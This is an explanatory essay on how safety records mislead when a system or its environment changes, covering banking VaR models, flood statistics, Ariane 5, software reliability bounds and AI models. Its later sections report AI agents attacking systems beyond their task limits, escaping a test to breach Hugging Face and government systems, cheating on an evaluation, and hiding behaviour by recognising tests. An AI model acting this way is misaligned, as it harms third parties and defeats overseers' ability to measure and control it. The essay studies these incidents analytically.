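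The earlier record did contain evidence that the models were inaccurate, but it was misleading about the direction of the error. Bank 2 had no exceedances in more than five years, which would happen by chance less than once in 700,000 tries if its VaR were correct. A manager who noticed this in May 2007 could reasonably have concluded that the bank was overstating its risk. The lack of exceedances was partly due to the banks' recorded trading results, which included fees and other income that the VaR estimates left out and so looked better than the results from the positions alone.

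GARCH models handle volatility differently. They update the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, every day:

tomorrow's variance = b₀ + b₁ × today's variance + b₂ × (today's surprise)²

The surprise is the gap between the day's result and the expected one. With illustrative values of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 for the three constants, the variance averages 1. If a loss of five standard deviations occurs when the variance is at its average, the next day's variance is 0.05 + 0.85 + 0.10 × 25 = 3.4, and the VaR rises by 84%. In historical simulation, the same loss is only one of 750 daily results, so it barely changes the estimate.

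In the crisis, the GARCH model had fewer exceedances than the bank's own VaR at four of the five banks, with little clustering, but still two to three times as many as it should have had. It also tended to overreact after a very large one-day loss, and because it used only the bank's total results, it could not show which positions were dangerous. More importantly for early warning, such a model reacts only after results have become volatile. Before the crisis, up to June 2007, its average VaR was roughly half the banks' own figure.

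The banks could have anticipated this from their experience in 1998. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Losses exceeded VaR on 16 of about 3,640 bank-days, whereas a correct 1% VaR would have been exceeded on about 36. Fourteen of the 16 came between August and October 1998, after Russia's default. The rate was 3.6% in those three months and 0.06% in the rest of the record. On the three days when one bank's losses exceeded its VaR, the excess averaged more than three times the VaR.

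In the 1998 crisis, the GARCH model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks with exceedances, while the banks' own estimates changed by between −20% and +30%. The GARCH estimates had started much lower, so they still had 20 exceedances in the three months, compared with the banks' 14. Total losses beyond the two sets of estimates were similar. The GARCH model's advantage was its lower VaRs in normal times, which would have let banks hold less capital for about the same protection in the crisis.

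Berkowitz and O'Brien also note that regulators required banks to use at least a year of market history, which prevented their estimates from adjusting quickly. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that estimates were also overcautious in calm periods because supervisors penalized banks for too many exceedances but not for too few. Such penalties give a bank a reason to report a high VaR, and a padded estimate hides small increases in risk.

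### The belief in a safer era

The banks' short histories mattered more because the years they left out were unlike the years they used. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compared the two periods in a February 2009 speech. He began with the "25-standard deviation" remark from August 2007 and concluded that the models were wrong.

Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, called the years from 1998 to 2007 the "Golden Decade" and compared them with British data going back to 1857. The long-run standard deviation was about four times the decade's for economic growth, five times for unemployment, seven for inflation and twelve for earnings. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years recession. In the worst of the 25 years to 2007, output fell by 1.4%, while the full record implied a once-in-25-years fall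 of 3.8%.

The difference was harder to see in share prices because the standard deviation of monthly changes was 4.1% both in the decade and over three centuries of data. But *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy the tails are, was 16 times higher in the long record. The worst month of the South Sea Bubble's collapse in 1720 would have been a 12.7-sigma event under the decade's distribution.

Haldane estimated how much this error would have distorted the price of insurance against a fall in share prices. An investor can buy such insurance as a *put option*, which gives the right to sell at a fixed price. If the long record reflected the true risk, a seller who relied on the Golden Decade would have charged about 45% too little to cover any fall below the current price. To cover only further falls after prices had halved, the seller would have charged nearly 90% too little, or about £10 for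 cover worth £100.

The long record can also be questioned as a reference class. It includes two world wars, and few people would price an option in 2007 using data from 1720. The gap is much smaller in Haldane's house-price data, which start in 1954 and have a long-run standard deviation only 1.6 times the decade's. Some of the calm may also have come from a real change. The Bank of England had targeted inflation since 1992, which plausibly made inflation steadier but doesn't guarantee that share prices won't halve.

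In Haldane's account, bankers and officials believed that advances in risk management, including VaR after the 1987 crash and stress tests after 1998, had opened a new era of higher returns and lower risk. This belief that the process had changed gave people a reason to ignore the older data, and they underestimated the risk as a result. Believing that "this time is different" can therefore lead people to overlook a danger as well as help them notice one.

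Some made-up numbers show how little support the calm decade gave to the claim. If the long record suggests a 5% chance of a crisis each year, and the new era would bring that down to 0.5%, ten quiet years are only 1.6 times as probable in the new era. Someone who had started at even odds should have ended up 61% confident in it. The estimated risk for the next year would then be

0.61 × 0.5% + 0.39 × 5% ≈ 2.2%

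That is more than four times the new-era figure. A bank could justify using 0.5% as its estimate only if it was almost certain of the change.

Haldane attributes the error partly to *disaster myopia*, the tendency to give a disaster less weight as it recedes into the past, until people treat its probability as zero. But he also recalls a meeting at which a banker told officials that staff had no incentive to run severe stress tests, because in a crisis that bad they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. If that was common, many banks may have used mild scenarios without believing in a new era, and cited it as a respectable excuse. Regulators later made banks include a period of stress in their calculations, which a later section examines.

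### Floods and the opposite error

Analysts can also see a change where there is none, or correct for a real one so badly that they make the estimate worse. Hydrologists have argued about this since 2008. Engineers usually size a flood wall by fitting a distribution to each year's highest river level and finding the level with, say, a 1% chance of being reached in a year. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all assume stationarity, meaning that the distribution does not change over time. Average sea level is the only exception.

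In *Stationarity is dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that engineers could no longer assume that nature fluctuates within an unchanging range. People throughout the developed world had designed water systems on that assumption, they wrote, and climate change had undermined it. By their figures, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of which has to last for decades. They still wanted more observations, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management* reported that they thought models could never replace these.

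Part of the dispute that followed was about what "stationary" means. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, pointed out that a stationary process can change all the time, as the weather does. They proposed reserving "nonstationary" for changes that someone can predict from known causes. In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (2015), the two hydrologists wrote that there was no doubt the climate was changing.

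The practical disagreement is over how to treat an apparent trend. A river might alternate between dry spells, when the chance of a severe flood is 0.5% a year, and wet spells, when it is 2%, each lasting about 30 years. A record that starts in a dry spell and ends in a wet one shows a fourfold increase in risk, but the next switch will bring the risk back to 0.5%, so an engineer who extends the trend will overestimate later risk. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* makes this objection to extending trends, using long records in which local trends are common but eventually reverse. However, 2% is the right estimate for next year's flood, so anyone planning only a few years ahead would also be wrong to dismiss the wet spell as a fluctuation.

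Fitting a trend also makes an estimate less precise, even when the trend is real. Suppose an engineer has 40 years of annual flood peaks that vary independently, and wants to estimate the average peak 30 years after the record ends. A simple average of the 40 values has a standard error, or typical error from chance alone, of 0.16 standard deviations. A straight line fitted to the values and extended 30 years has a standard error of 0.70, more than four times as large. The line has a lower average squared error only if the true trend has moved the average by more than about 0.55 standard deviations over the 40 years.

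*Stationarity is undead* (2015) argues that the extra uncertainty of nonstationary models can cancel out their benefits. It recommends keeping stationary models for practical design work, with a realistic allowance for uncertainty and for long wet or dry spells. *Untenable nonstationarity* (Serinaldi, 2018) calls for a closer look at the statistical trend tests that many studies had used to justify nonstationary models.

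Long spells produce false trends in those tests, but a standard test also misses many real trends. In the 40-year example, the straight line would be the better choice if the trend were one and a half times the break-even size, but the test would miss a trend of that size about two times in three. An engineer who keeps the old flood estimate because the test found no trend is therefore relying on evidence almost as weak as the twenty quiet years.

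The two camps are closer when the cause of a change is known. *In defence of stationarity* accepts nonstationary models for planned changes, such as a new dam. For past changes with a known cause, such as the growth of a city, it recommends adapting the old observations to future conditions. If new paving raises flood peaks by 20%, for example, an engineer can add 20% to the peaks recorded before the paving and then fit a single distribution to all of them. The camps still disagree about whether climate projections are reliable enough for the same treatment. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* says that recent projections of rainfall and river flow had not proved correct, and warns that such projections can give a false impression of certainty.

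### Evidence that can come before the losses

Because losses arrive too late and trends are ambiguous, a claim that the process has changed has to rest on other evidence. The most useful kinds are a known mechanism, a measured change in its inputs, and a change in the events that usually precede losses.

A mechanism is an account of how new conditions would produce more or fewer losses. Almost anyone can invent one after the fact, so it is more convincing if it also predicts something an analyst can check. For example, the theory that securitization had weakened screening implied that default models should do worst on borrowers with few documents, as they did from 2003.

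Measuring the inputs shows whether the mechanism is at work and how strongly. Anyone who followed the mortgage market could have seen that lenders were selling a growing share of their subprime loans. The equivalent figure for Long-Term Capital Management was the amount that other funds had borrowed to hold the same trades, but nobody could calculate that total in 1998.

Precursors can reveal a change before anyone has explained it. The mortgage model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 underestimated defaults on 2001 loans, and an analyst could have known this by the end of 2003, more than three years before the crisis. At that point the 2001 recession was a reasonable alternative explanation, but it became less convincing when the errors grew on loans made in 2003 and 2004, after the recession had ended.

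Because precursors are more frequent than disasters, they can change an estimate quickly. In the earlier example, five near misses in five years are about 1,100 times as probable at the new rate as at the old one. Seeing them would raise the estimated probability of a change from 1% to 92%. But if the operator had just introduced a rule that made staff report ten times as many incidents, the same five reports would not indicate extra danger. Precursors can also become rarer while the risk grows, as price gaps did when other funds copied LTCM. An analyst needs some idea of the mechanism to know which precursors to count and what a change in them means.

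Claims that a process has become safer need the same evidence. That evidence existed for the shuttle's engines, because failures became rarer after engineers fixed particular faults. In banking's new era, the proposed mechanism was better risk management, and the precursors looked excellent, with low volatility and hardly any exceedances. But the inputs suggested that risk was growing, because by Haldane's figures banks' balance sheets more than tripled between October 1998 and June 2007, and banks funded much of that growth with borrowed money.

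## When a safety record passes from an old system to a new one

When an organisation replaces a working system, it may have years of experience with the old one and none with the new one, and it would like to use some of that experience as evidence for the new one. In the United States, a company can get simplified approval for a new medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. French railway law requires a change to leave a system at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite both rules and remark that nobody seemed to have worked out formally what such a comparison proves.

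IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, is much stricter and accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to the old ones. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too harsh. After a small change, the old results no longer come from the same process. They are still relevant, however, because small changes rarely make a reliable system much worse, although the first flight of Ariane 5 was an exception.

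### Ariane 5 and a number that was too large

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first took off on June 4, 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at roughly 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. An independent board set up by the European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996) traced the loss to a unit that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4 (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

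The inertial reference system measures a rocket's direction and movement so that the main computer can steer. Part of its software aligned the sensors while the rocket stood on the launch pad. The alignment served no purpose after lift-off, but the software kept running for about 40 seconds. Engineers had designed it this way more than ten years earlier so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

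The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the number had reached 10,000 on an Ariane 4 flight (an invented figure) and grew in proportion to speed, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is too large for the 16-bit format. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the real number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

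The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any error. An identical backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

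The backup was meant to protect against random hardware faults. If each unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently on a given flight, both would fail about once in a million flights. The second unit adds almost no protection against a fault in software that both units run.

The board found that this failure could not have happened on Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the number within its limit for the 40 seconds that mattered. Ariane 4's safe flights were therefore evidence about the software only at low horizontal speeds, and a thousand more would have added no evidence about higher speeds. Ariane 5 ran the same software at higher speeds, and reweighting the old record could not correct for this change because the record contained no flights at those speeds.

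Engineers had several opportunities to find the fault. They had identified seven variables that might cause such an error, and had protected four of them. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, so they left them unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier did not test the unit against it.

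The full-scale simulations of the flight used a software model instead of the real unit, partly because the project regarded the unit as already qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with Ariane 5's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. One such simulation before the launch would have been better evidence about the unit's safety on Ariane 5 than its entire Ariane 4 record. The board recommended that the project list every assumption in the software about the values it would receive, and check each one.

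### How much of the old record carries over

Even if engineers cannot find every such assumption, they can calculate how much their confidence in the replacement affects the result. Littlewood and colleagues' method deals with the probability that a system, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, fails when it is needed. An analyst supplies an upper limit on the old system's failure probability, their confidence in that limit, and their confidence that the new system is no worse.

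An ordinary Bayesian calculation, like Laplace's rule of succession, also needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate. This method needs only the beliefs the analyst can justify. It then searches every set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs and gives the highest expected failure rate that any set produces.

Suppose the analyst is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts never overlap, so the analyst can count on both beliefs being true with a probability of only 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. If both are true, the new system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Otherwise nothing excludes a system that fails every time. The worst-case expected failure rate before any tests is

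0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

or 11.1%, which is 111 times the old system's limit. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for a process that may have changed, with the new rate set as high as it can go.

Failure-free tests of the new system quickly reduce the worst-case expected failure rate. The table gives this rate for three degrees of confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

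| Tests without a failure | 90% confident | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

Ten tests have a large effect because a system that always fails would fail the first one. After ten clean tests, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in ten demands. In this example, doubt about the improvement matters a great deal before testing but hardly at all after 1,000 tests.

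But the figure never falls below 0.1%, even after a million clean tests. The analyst has said only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no worse, so the worst case is that both fail exactly once in 1,000. To get a lower figure, the analyst needs some reason to think that the old system was much safer than that limit. If the analyst were 50% confident that the old system had no faults, 10,000 clean tests would bring the figure for the new system down to 0.0037%.

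When the analyst knows more about the old system, a small doubt about whether the new one is an improvement becomes the main obstacle to a low estimate. In another of their examples, the analyst has a complete probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, with an average of 0.1%. After 100,000 clean tests, the worst-case figure for the new system is 0.0026% if the analyst is certain it is no worse than the old one, and 0.0114% if the analyst is 90% sure. In the second case, no amount of testing lowers the figure below about 0.0086%, because the analyst hasn't said which of the old system's possible failure rates go with the 10% chance that the new system is worse, and the worst case assigns that chance to the lowest ones.

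Littlewood and colleagues show that treating a new system exactly like the old one can be too optimistic once test results come in, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail once in 10 demands or once in 10,000. In the first case the new system fails once in 1,000 demands, and in the second it is just as good as the old one. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an analyst who uses the old system's two rates will rule out the rate of 1 in 10 and expect a failure rate of 0.01%. The correct figure is 0.036%, because the improvement made the bad case much harder to detect. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

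The same mathematics applies if the system stays the same and its environment changes. The paper cites Ariane 5, where people wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding. With the figures from the first example, 90% confidence in that belief would have left a worst-case failure risk of 11% for the unit's first flight. That calculation would have shown that the Ariane 4 record was no substitute for a simulation, though it could not have found the fault. The authors accept that their worst cases may sometimes be too pessimistic to use directly, and suggest using them to check how much confidence in the improvement a more optimistic estimate implicitly requires.

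### What makes an improvement believable

Some reasons for confidence in a new system are much stronger than others. Salako and colleagues describe a case in which engineers add an independent monitor to an old safety system, and the monitor can also trigger the safety action. The new system fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too, so it is very probably at least as safe. Fixing a known fault usually helps too, but it occasionally introduces another. A better development process is weaker evidence, because it makes new systems better on average, but any particular one may be an exception.

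They also found that a longer record for the old system can eventually weaken the case for the new one. In their example, a company has tested a self-driving car in city A and wants to use it in city B. It needs to show that the car will have fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. The company is 90% confident that the true rate in each city is at most one per 10 billion miles, and 95% confident that city B is no more dangerous for the car than city A.

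If the car has never driven in city B, their formula gives a worst-case confidence of 94% in the company's claim after 460 million miles in city A without a death. The confidence falls to 86% after 10 billion such miles and to below 0.1% after 100 billion. Such a long record suggests the car is almost perfectly safe in city A. But the company's stated beliefs still allow for a car that is almost perfect in city A and just over the limit in city B, and this combination best explains the longest records. More miles in city A would never rule it out, but engineers who understood why the car was so safe there perhaps could.

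### From a thousand test queries to a deployment

Developers of *language models* (AI systems that generate text in response to a query) replace their systems far more often than railways or space agencies do. A new release may be more capable than the last one, have access to more tools, and run in settings where no earlier model has run. Even with a single model, developers have to extend results from a test set, typically of hundreds or thousands of queries, to a deployment where users may send billions a day.

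Suppose a model answers 900 test queries without giving any harmful information. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.33%, or 300 failures in 90,000 queries. A query that gets a safe answer in the test may get a harmful one later, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query. They did this either by generating many answers or by calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer is like a near miss, since it reveals some danger even if no harmful answer appears in the test.

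The method then looks at how this probability grows for the riskiest queries as the number of queries increases. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the growth should often follow a regular pattern. In simplified form,

−log(probability for the riskiest query in n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. The researchers estimated them from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended the curve to larger values of n. In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in queries reduces the logarithm by a third. The first two rows are test results and the last two are forecasts.

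| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The researchers tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, using large numbers of queries they had generated asking for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared forecasts from small samples with results from larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

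Over a range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the result, which is a wide margin for a safety estimate. The average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so the average gap between forecast and result was still less than two percentage points.

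Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown when given one of many different descriptions of its job. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, so the model might behave differently in real work.

In all these tests, the small and large samples came from the same pool of queries. The researchers say they did not study what happens if the queries change, and note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it. Their method therefore helps with a small sample and a heavy tail, as long as the process stays the same. A forecast for one model used in one way may not hold for the next model, or for the same model with new tools.

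### Models that recognise a test

Test queries can also differ from real ones if a model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it treats as real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.98%. If the share it recognises rises to 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 0.79%. The model appears to have become about a fifth safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

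An error of a fifth is small compared with the others in this section, but it could be much larger if the model mainly recognises the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave. This is plausible because scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving may look artificial. The measured rate also excludes any recognition that researchers cannot detect. However, the figures come from one experimental run and do not show how much recognition changed the model's behaviour. They matter to an inherited record mainly because a model may score better on the same test partly by recognising it more often.

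### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran three OpenAI models through a simulated cybersecurity exercise to see whether they would attack software outside the limits of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none.

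Using the Sol result to estimate Astra's attack rate would have given a figure too low by a factor of 4.6, and using the GPT-5.5 result would have given an estimate of zero. The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol, though other totals would also produce them. If each model did have 48 runs, a gap this large between Astra and Sol would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, since 48 runs without an attack do not rule out a 6% attack rate.

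The results don't estimate how often Astra attacks real systems, because AISI switched off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity and used no live systems. The main limitation AISI named was *simulation awareness*, the possibility that the model behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could also have affected the comparison between models if one noticed more than another. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the task's limits more clearly.

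The rate of completed attacks also depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If Astra and Sol had both tried in 30% of runs, success rates of 97% and 21% would produce the reported figures. AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an older model's clean record may mean only that it lacked the ability to do harm, which would not make a more capable successor safe.

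Results published in December 2026 show how abruptly ability can change. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Twelve successes out of twelve imply a success rate of at least 78% at the 95% confidence level, though only for this network and set-up.

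The set-up was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than planned. AISI says it will correct this in future versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits, including the absence of human defenders and the removal of the models' safeguards. These limits make the result a poor guide to the risk for a real company. They do less to explain why Sol failed and the newer models succeeded, assuming that all three started with the same access.

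The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The agency based this unusually direct advice on a measured change in AI ability, before it had a series of losses to count. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

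### When the test itself caused the damage

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its cybersecurity tests. In August METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

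Before July, a developer could have pointed to every earlier test that had caused no outside damage. Such a record depends on the barriers around a test as well as the models inside it, so it is weak evidence about a model that is better at getting past those barriers. The breach alone cannot show whether the risk had recently risen, but the later results for Astra make a real change more believable. The 1,200 agents were also not 1,200 independent trials, because agents that can influence one another may fail hundreds at a time.

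Later that month, Anthropic disclosed an incident that looks more like the Ariane 5 failure. According to Help Net Security, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because an error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Behaviour that would have been harmless in a closed simulation harmed real organisations because the environment had changed. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files.

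These incidents show that the harm can occur outside a simulation, a possibility that a clean record from earlier models could not have ruled out. We cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests and deployments in which nothing went wrong. The count of incidents may also be too low, since it includes only those that somebody noticed and disclosed.

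### Where newer versions were safer

New models have also improved on old ones. AISI's first report on trends in advanced AI, from late 2025, examined how long its testers took to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safety rules on a wide range of requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Anyone who assumed that safeguards would stay as weak as in the earliest models would have overestimated how easy later models were to misuse.

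The improvement was limited, because the testers eventually got past every system's safeguards and protection varied widely between models. But developers had worked on the safeguards, so the improvement had a known cause, and AISI measured the effect directly. The case for safer shuttle engines also rested on a known cause and a directly measured effect.

Astra was better than its predecessors in one respect. It often asked for permission before an attack, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But the request got an automatic reply telling the model to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes proceeded as if that were approval. If a person had answered, asking might have prevented some of the attacks.

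A claim that a new model is "no worse" has to specify the type of failure. The 2025 report found that protection against misuse had improved and that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour of their own. Within a year, AISI reported attacks outside the permitted limits in 29.2% of Astra's simulated runs. It had based part of that test on what it learned from earlier incidents, and it says that finding failures no previous model has shown is an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

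## The argument that AI makes past safety records misleading

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that an older model's clean record can be weak evidence about its successors. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far may also be weak evidence about the future. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control over its future. The argument has four steps:

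1. No AI catastrophe has happened so far, but during that time AI systems had limited abilities, people carried out the important steps and organisations adopted the technology slowly.
2. The ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe depend on at least some of those conditions weakening.
3. AI development is weakening them quickly compared with the length of the record.
4. The record therefore does not set a useful upper limit on future risk.

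The first three steps are reasons to think that the process has probably changed, but they don't show that the risk is high. They give no value for the new rate, which could be tiny if safeguards improve along with the systems. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely, or very unlikely, therefore needs a separate argument about the new rate that doesn't rely on past years without a catastrophe.

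AI progress can be fast while present risk is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Why the three conditions matter

A modest change in any of these conditions can greatly alter the final risk. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and an AI system has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each. It completes the plan about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10). If its chance of success at each step rises to 90%, which is less than double, it completes the plan 35% of the time, or about 360 times as often. If a person had been stopping nine plans out of ten, removing that person would multiply the risk by another ten.

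Counting completed plans in the earlier period would have given almost no warning of this. Counting partly completed plans would have given more warning, because the weaker system would still have completed the first five steps in about 3% of attempts.

The second step of the argument needs only some of the conditions to weaken, because the proposed routes to catastrophe differ. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would need a more capable system, but a person could still do the laboratory work. A system that escaped its developer's control would need ability and some freedom to act without approval, but not wide adoption. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, began in one developer's test. Only a gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI, across many companies and governments, would need wide adoption, so slow adoption is much more reassuring about this route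 than about the other two.

### What a few quiet years can rule out

Suppose the record starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. After four years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the annual risk is

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

So the record would rule out very little even if nothing had changed. Counting from 1956, when a workshop launched AI as a field, lowers the limit to about 4%, but only by adding decades of programs that could not have hurt many people.

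Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. By the rule of three, n harmless conversations leave an upper limit of 3/n on the risk in each one. At that limit, the expected number of catastrophes in the next n conversations is three, however large n is.

More time would normally solve this problem. Thirty years without a catastrophe under stable conditions would lower the limit to 9.5% a year. But if conditions change so much every two years that older experience no longer counts, the usable record never exceeds two years, and the limit stays at 78% however long the world goes without a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast AI is changing, which is why the third step compares the speed of change with the length of the record.

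### How fast AI ability is growing

The best-known measure of this speed is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Length means the time a human expert takes to do the task, not the time the model spends on it. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same ones. It then fits a logistic curve, as mortgage analysts did for defaults, to estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length.

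*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 11 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every four months.

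These estimates are less exact than they look. The older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, and changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. At one doubling every four months, the top of that range is 14 months of progress ahead of the bottom. But all models attempt the same tasks, so much of this error should shift their estimates in the same direction and affect the trend less.

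METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluation treated cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

In November METR published new measurements that included longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Models did worse when tasks required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

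Data from real work show rapid improvement, but also a large gap from benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Researchers may have changed the kinds of task they gave the agents, so the increase may not reflect ability alone. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

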